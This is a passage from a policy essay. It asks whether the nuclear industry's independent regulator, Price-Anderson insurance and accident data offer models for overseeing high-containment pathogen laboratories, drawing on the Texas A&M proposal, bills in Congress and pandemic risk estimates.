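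The damage could spread even without new laws. Since 1957, American law has limited what nuclear companies must pay after an accident and provided a shared source of compensation. Laboratories have no comparable arrangement, and no university could afford to compensate the victims of a pandemic. Insurers might refuse to cover any institution with a high-containment laboratory, and a university might close its own laboratory to protect its hospital and cancer center. Foreign governments might stop sharing samples with American scientists, as some foreign laboratories did after the anthrax letters.

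### Why it may overstate the danger

A meltdown gives nobody a reason to want more reactors, but people in a pandemic want vaccines and treatments as soon as possible, whatever started it, and they need biologists to develop them. This may be the most important difference, and the growth of biodefense research after the anthrax letters offers some support for it.

COVID-19 is also a partial test of whether a laboratory accident would slow biomedical research as reactor accidents slowed nuclear power. The pandemic killed more than a million people in the United States, and most Americans came to suspect that it started in a laboratory. Yet most still supported government spending on science, and the restrictions that followed stopped only a tiny part of biomedical research. Proof of a laboratory origin would make some difference, especially to people who now doubt it, but the difference would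 have to be enormous to produce anything like the nuclear slowdown.

Demand for medicine offers only partial protection, however. Drug companies still came under lasting rules after thalidomide, and mRNA vaccine projects faced cuts in 2025.

The evidence suggests that the comparison with nuclear power overstates the danger to most of biomedicine when an accident causes few deaths or its cause is disputed. The evidence is much weaker for a pandemic proven to have started in a laboratory, because no field of science has ever accidentally caused so many deaths and then had to face the public.

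### Accidents and deliberate attacks

Texas A&M's Bush School (2025) distinguishes biosecurity from biosafety, which protects people from biological agents in research and other work. The warning based on nuclear power often combines the two, but the history of reactors provides little evidence about misuse because no attack on a power reactor is known to have caused a major release of radiation. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima show how people react when a trusted institution fails, but people may react differently to a deliberate attack.

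The few relevant cases come from other fields. In 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that had recruited trained chemists, killed 13 people with the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway. Japan banned the possession of sarin within weeks but didn't restrict chemistry in general. The New Atlantis describes earlier public anger at American chemists for their work on poison gas in the First World War. The anger centered on weapons, and the chemical industry continued to grow. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program but kept its defensive research.

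In each of these cases, governments or the public distinguished the weapon from the science behind it. This may be easier after an attack because people can blame the attacker. It would be harder if the attacker were a scientist with official access to the pathogen, as the FBI concluded Bruce Ivins was, or had followed published research. In the dispute over the 2012 bird flu papers, the most common fear at first was that they would help someone make a weapon. The NSABB initially advised the researchers to leave out important details, then recommended publication with some revisions.

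An attack would probably lead to different restrictions than an accident would. Better ventilation and training can help prevent an escape, but they do nothing to stop someone who intends to release a pathogen. After an attack, governments would be more likely to limit who may handle dangerous organisms, order synthetic DNA or read certain results. Such limits could affect people who never enter a high-containment laboratory, including biologists who work only with computers. An attack could therefore lead to a wider backlash than an accident that killed as many people.

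Accidents and deliberate misuse can also overlap. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, told Axios that he worried most about an accidental release from a weapons program. Sverdlovsk was such an accident. A speaker at Brookings (2025) listed natural spillover, laboratory accidents and deliberate misuse as the three main ways a pandemic could start, but investigators might be unable to tell which had happened. People could then blame an enemy, a laboratory or nobody, depending largely on what they already believed.

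## Nuclear oversight as a model for laboratory oversight

Someone who doubts that a laboratory accident would ruin biomedicine might still want laboratories to copy parts of the nuclear system. Reactors have a regulator that isn't also responsible for promoting nuclear power, a compulsory insurance scheme, and enough data on errors for engineers to estimate the chance of an accident. Biosecurity specialists have proposed versions of all three for research.

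### The division of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote civilian nuclear power and ensure its safety. It paid for reactor research, helped companies build the first plants and then licensed those plants. The regulatory staff worked separately from the promoters after 1961, but both groups answered to the same commissioners. The conflict between these two roles became hard to ignore in 1972, when the AEC held long hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor if it loses its water. Some of the AEC's own experts doubted that the systems would work, and critics accused the agency of suppressing those doubts.

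Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974. The licensing and safety staff moved to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, while research, promotion and nuclear weapons went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Safety was only one reason for the split. After the 1973 oil embargo, the White House wanted a single agency to develop new energy sources, and such an agency couldn't credibly license reactors as well. No major accident prompted the change, so it is an example of a government strengthening oversight before a disaster, as biosecurity writers recommend.

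The United States separated nuclear regulation from promotion in 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulatory work of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The change prevented neither the accident at Three Mile Island four years later nor the fall in public support that followed. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, and the Kemeny commission concluded that the new agency still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Japan is better evidence for separating the two roles, because its regulator belonged to the ministry promoting nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident.

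Britain has tried the same reform in laboratories. In 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in cattle escaped from Pirbright, a site shared by a government-funded institute and a vaccine company. The environment department inspected the site and also paid for much of the institute's research. After a review criticized this arrangement, inspection passed to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Research at Pirbright continued, and the institute later opened a £135 million high-containment building. The change of regulator may not explain this, since the escape made no people ill and farmers want research on the disease, but the case does show that separation can work for laboratories.

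### The Texas A&M proposal

American pathogen research has a conflict of interest similar to the AEC's. NIH pays for much of the research and also writes safety guidelines for it. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the program for listed pathogens, which regulates some of their own laboratories. Snyder and colleagues want Congress to give these oversight powers to an independent authority that would neither conduct nor fund risky research.

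The authority would write legally binding rules, register and inspect laboratories, and control imports of human and animal pathogens. It would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Its rules would apply no matter who paid for the research. Snyder and colleagues cite an estimate that private organizations do a quarter of American research on human pathogens, and that about a quarter of that work has no federal oversight.

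In 2022, a city official discovered nearly a thousand mice and samples of about 20 infectious agents in a warehouse in Reedley, California. The CDC decided that it had no authority to test the samples or help with the cleanup.

The authority's powers would depend on the risk:

| Type of work | Role of the authority |
| --- | --- |
| Research that could make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic | Decides whether it may begin |
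| Other dual-use research of concern | Lets the institution decide, but can overrule a serious error |
| Other work with dangerous pathogens, mainly those in risk groups 3 and 4 | Sets and enforces safety standards |
| Everything else | Offers voluntary guidance |

The regulator could exempt low-risk strains, remove organisms from its list and suspend rules that hindered the response to an outbreak. Researchers could appeal to a board that included outside experts.

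Enforcement would usually begin with helping the laboratory find and fix the cause of a problem. Penalties would follow if the laboratory delayed the fix or repeated the offense, and would apply immediately if someone had been reckless or broken the rules on purpose. A separate office would give advice, and laboratories that followed it would have legal protection. This approach is much gentler than the penalties in the July 2026 funding policy.

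Snyder and colleagues' plan is legally weak because it calls for a single director whom the president could remove only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that arrangement at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020. A commission with several members would once have been safer, but Trump's dismissal of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission member in 2025 suggests that it might not guarantee independence either.

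### Whether a separate regulator would raise costs

The main objection to this model is that a regulator would gradually make harmless work more expensive. People blame regulators for accidents but rarely for discoveries that nobody made, so officials have more reason to add rules than to remove them. Separating regulation from promotion could make this worse, because an agency with no duty to promote research gains nothing when research succeeds. Official guides for American reactors multiplied in the 1970s, but the growth began under the Atomic Energy Commission, before the two roles were separated, so separation can't be the only cause.

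Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that biosafety rules have tended to accumulate because nobody knows which precautions work. One high-containment institution told them it spends more than $1 million and 1,000 hours of staff time a year on compliance. They expect a single regulator to reduce that burden by ending duplicate inspections. They also want the regulator to fund experiments on which precautions matter and to drop the precautions that don't. Some researchers they consulted replied that even a simplification would disrupt their work.

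The proposed standards would also cover every organism in risk group 3, which includes the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The new regulator would therefore oversee ordinary tuberculosis laboratories, although most of them already follow similar guidelines.

Snyder and colleagues also point to Switzerland, Canada and Britain, which have stricter and more unified rules and still produce a lot of research. They compare publications in biology, biomedicine and health from 2020:

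| Country | Publications per million people | Publications per $1 million of government research funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 874 | 7 |
| Canada | 1,263 | 46 |
| Switzerland | 2,623 | 64 |
| Britain | 1,234 | 24 |

The last column is close to meaningless because it includes the whole NIH budget for the United States but only one national foundation's grants for Switzerland, leaving out the universities' core funding and the large Swiss drug companies. Publications per person are a fairer measure, but they cover all of biology and medicine, so a regulator could halve virologists' output without visibly changing the total. A better test would compare Canadian pathogen research before and after December 2015, when the country's licensing law came fully into force.

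These countries still provide reasonable evidence that strict laboratory rules don't cripple the life sciences as a whole. About 95 percent of the facilities that Canada licenses to work with pathogens handle organisms in risk group 2, such as salmonella, so Canadian licensing covers far more low-risk laboratories than the Texas A&M standards would. Whether such rules slow the riskiest specialties is unknown.

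### The idea in Congress

The proposal has had influential support. In April 2025, a congressional commission on biotechnology, whose 11 members included four sitting members of Congress, unanimously recommended a single body for biosecurity. That September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, agreed that such an agency should be "agile and independent" and also wanted it to work closely with companies (NTI, 2025).

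Congress has considered narrower bills. In March 2025, Republican Rand Paul and Democrat Gary Peters introduced the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025). It would create an independent nine-member board, including five scientists and two national security experts from outside government. The board could block federal funding for risky projects, but it would have no power over private research and wouldn't set laboratory safety standards. A Senate committee approved the bill 11 to 2 that July, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The same committee had approved an earlier version 8 to 1 in the previous Congress, but the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025) notes that the full Senate never voted on it. The new bill was still on the Senate calendar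 in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 854 (119th) Bill Overview*.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced a different bill in January 2026. It would mainly require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but one section would direct the White House to look for gaps in oversight and plan how to consolidate it. *Transforming American Biosecurity*, a briefing from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), calls this the first legislative step toward a single oversight body. FAS wants any new agency to test rules on a small scale before imposing them and to revise them regularly, which would partly address the concern that rules accumulate and are never removed.

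A House subcommittee held a hearing on biotechnology and biosecurity in September 2026, with Gigi Gronvall among the witnesses. By early December there were no reports of a floor vote on Paul's bill or Cotton's, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. The review board in the July 2026 policy is the closest thing to an independent reviewer so far, but it advises funding agencies, and a later president could abolish it.

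### How nuclear insurance works

In the 1950s, insurers together would cover a nuclear plant for at most about $60 million, and companies refused to build reactors if a larger claim could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy all the private insurance they could get. The government promised another $500 million per accident, and the law capped total liability at the sum of the two.

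Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. Each large plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must pay up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly installments. That brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, though the law commits Congress to considering further help. After a serious release of radiation, victims don't have to prove that anyone was negligent.

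Under the scheme, each owner could have to pay for another company's accident, which gives all of them a reason to care about safety across the industry. After the Three Mile Island accident, the scheme's insurers began covering evacuees' living expenses within days and eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs.

The liability cap is low for a severe accident. TEPCO has paid more than ¥10 trillion, around $70 billion, in compensation for Fukushima. Sebastian Farquhar and two colleagues, who study large-scale risks, point out that a cap can encourage companies to take too much risk, because someone else bears the largest losses. Reactor owners also don't have to set aside their shared contributions in advance, so the money might be hard to collect if an accident damaged the whole industry.

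### Insurance for risky research

In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) proposed adding the expected cost of an accident to the price of a research grant. They argue that the risks of an experiment are easier to estimate than its benefits, since nobody knows what research will discover. Scientists on a grant committee could keep judging the benefits as they do now, but a risky project would have to be worth its full cost to society.

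One way to put a price on the risk of accidents is to make laboratories liable for them even without negligence, and require them to buy insurance, since no university could pay for a pandemic itself. The leak at Pirbright shows why the law would have to change. Prosecutors couldn't prove that any particular party had been negligent, so farmers, consumers and the government bore the costs. Insurers would charge less for safer laboratories, which would give researchers a reason to invest in better precautions.

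The basic premium is the yearly probability of an accident multiplied by the damage the insurer would have to cover. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of that probability for laboratories working on new, potentially pandemic strains. High-containment laboratories in the United States had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years of work, or a 0.2 percent chance per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this by their estimate of the chance that such an infection would spread widely, roughly 5 to 60 percent. This gave each laboratory a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic in a given year.

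The virologist Ron Fouchier, who led one of the disputed bird flu studies, replied with an estimate for similar work in his group's Rotterdam laboratory. After allowing for its additional precautions, such as special equipment and vaccinated staff, he expected such work to cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

The table shows the premium with a $16 billion cap, like the one for reactors, and without a cap. The uncapped figures assume a pandemic that kills 2 million people, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, and count each death as a loss of $1 million. They exclude the insurer's expenses and profit.

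| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year | Yearly premium with a $16 billion cap | Yearly premium without a cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 1 in 1,000 | $16 million | $2 billion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 1 in 10,000 | $1.6 million | $200 million |
| Fouchier | Less than 1 in 33 billion | Less than 50 cents | About $60 at most |

Under the same cap, the premium could be $16 million by Lipsitch and Inglesby's higher estimate or less than 50 cents by Fouchier's, a difference of more than 30 million times. An average NIH project costs about $600,000 a year, so even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate would make the research nearly four times as expensive.

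The two sides disagree mainly about whether to judge a laboratory by the record of others or by its own precautions. An average from many laboratories can overstate the risk at a very careful one. But Fouchier's figure comes from multiplying the effects of several precautions that nobody had measured well, and a single mistake or dishonest worker can defeat more than one of them. His figure is also longer than the age of the universe, which makes it much harder to believe than one in the thousands of years.

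Farquhar and colleagues hope that insurers would settle such disputes, because a company that misjudges the risk loses money. This works for car insurance, where companies see thousands of crashes a year. But if a dozen laboratories did this kind of work, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a pandemic, insurers would wait more than 800 years on average for a single pandemic they could use to correct their prices. They would probably charge a lot for the uncertainty or refuse to sell the insurance. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that no working market exists and suggest that governments could subsidize the development of risk models.

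The cap would also leave the public with more than 99 percent of the loss in the table's example, so the premium would reflect only a tiny part of the harm. Victims would have to show which laboratory had caused the outbreak, so nobody would have received anything for COVID-19 so far. A laboratory that feared a huge claim would also have one more reason to hide an infection.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose an alternative in which a public body estimates the risk and charges laboratories directly. Such a charge wouldn't depend on tracing an outbreak, and it could cover deliberate misuse. But the officials would face political pressure and would have to choose between the same disputed estimates.

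Insurance is more practical for smaller accidents. Switzerland requires laboratories that do moderate- or high-risk work to insure themselves for 20 million francs against harm to people and property, and for 2 million francs against environmental damage. Those amounts might compensate the victims of a local outbreak, but they would be trivial compared with the damage from a pandemic.

### Accident data from reactors and laboratories

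Nuclear engineers estimate accident risks by listing the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and then tracing what might happen next, including whether a pump starts and whether an operator notices the problem. They give each outcome a probability and multiply the probabilities along each sequence of events. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 1,000 attempts, both should fail about once in a million, unless something like a flood disables them together.

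The first large quantified risk assessment of nuclear reactors, which the NRC published in 1975, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review panel later found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. But the study had found that small leaks and human errors accounted for much of the risk, and both played a part in the accident. Quantified risk assessment was more useful for finding weak points than for producing a reliable estimate of total risk.

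Engineers have since improved these estimates because reactors produce so much data. Operators must report significant faults to the NRC, and the operators' institute shares the lessons. The number of reactors and how long each has run are also public knowledge.

Laboratories lack most of the oversight that nuclear plants have. Snyder and colleagues report that no complete list of American BSL-3 laboratories exists. The program for listed pathogens publishes only totals, and the public can't see incident reports filed under NIH's guidelines. Investigators often can't explain the infections that do come to light. A 1979 analysis of more than 4,000 infections caught in laboratories found no immediate cause for 80 percent. A review of 309 infections between 2000 and 2021 put the share at 9 percent, but scientists are more likely to publish cases they understand.

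During the funding pause that began in 2014, the US government commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. The final report, published in 2016, ran to about 1,000 pages and is the most ambitious assessment so far. The analysts had so little information about mistakes in laboratories that they borrowed rates of human error from other industries, including nuclear power. They didn't try to quantify the benefits.

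Gryphon could therefore estimate relative risk but could not reliably estimate absolute risk. The expected harm from a laboratory is the number of escapes per year, multiplied by the chance that an escape causes a pandemic, multiplied by the damage. If the same laboratory handles two strains in the same way, the unknown number of escapes is the same for both, so it cancels out when one risk is divided by the other. Analysts can then say that one strain is, for example, five times as dangerous as another. Farquhar and colleagues reasonably call Gryphon's results quantitative, but an insurer needs an estimate of absolute risk to set a premium.

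Regulators can still use relative risk to identify the few projects that deserve the most attention, even if nobody knows how dangerous any of them is.

Better data would require people to admit mistakes, and they have reasons not to. In 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported 30 vials of plague bacteria missing. A jury acquitted him of lying about the vials but convicted him of other offenses, mostly financial, and he went to prison. Many scientists thought the prosecution grossly unfair.

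Snyder and colleagues want a separate incident board to collect confidential reports of accidents and near misses, as American aviation does. The authority's enforcement staff couldn't use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases such as recklessness or fraud. The board could also investigate accidents when a laboratory asks it to, and publish the lessons for others.

### What would transfer to laboratories

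Incident reporting looks like the best nuclear practice for laboratories to adopt. It would help whether Fouchier or Lipsitch is closer to the truth, and it would cost little compared with a new licensing system. Laboratories have an advantage over reactors because thousands of them repeat the same simple tasks every day. Researchers have begun to measure how often people spill liquids during routine work. It would take much longer to learn how often spills lead to infections and how often those infections spread.

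An independent regulator could also work, as Britain and Canada show, if its powers stayed focused on the riskiest research. Unlike Paul's bill and the 2026 policy, it would close the gap in oversight of private laboratories. Pandemic insurance is the least promising idea until someone can narrow the range of risk estimates, but insurance for local accidents would be feasible now.

The arrangements can also work against one another. If insurers raise premiums after a reported accident, laboratories will report fewer accidents. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases, but that would weaken the financial incentive to be safe. A regulator that relies heavily on cooperation, on the other hand, can leave too much of the checking to the companies it oversees. Snyder and colleagues admire the Federal Aviation Administration's approach, but the agency let Boeing employees do much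 of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

None of these arrangements is known to prevent backlash, except by preventing the accident. Three Mile Island happened under a separate regulator and a working insurance scheme, and public opinion still turned against new plants. The aftermath of the 737 MAX crashes is more encouraging. Investigators found a specific fault, regulators grounded one model for about 20 months in the United States, and people kept flying in other planes. A trusted incident board might help limit the response to a laboratory accident in the same way, if it could find the cause. But passengers had few alternatives to flying, so the investigation may not explain much of their willingness to keep flying.

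Openness about laboratory incidents could provoke a backlash, as the CDC's disclosures helped to do in 2014. But the Galveston National Laboratory in Texas publishes its incidents, and Snyder and colleagues believe, on anecdotal evidence, that this has helped to keep the trust of people who live nearby. If they are right, laboratories would need to start publishing minor incidents long before a serious one, because people who first hear of past accidents after a disaster will probably assume they had been hidden.
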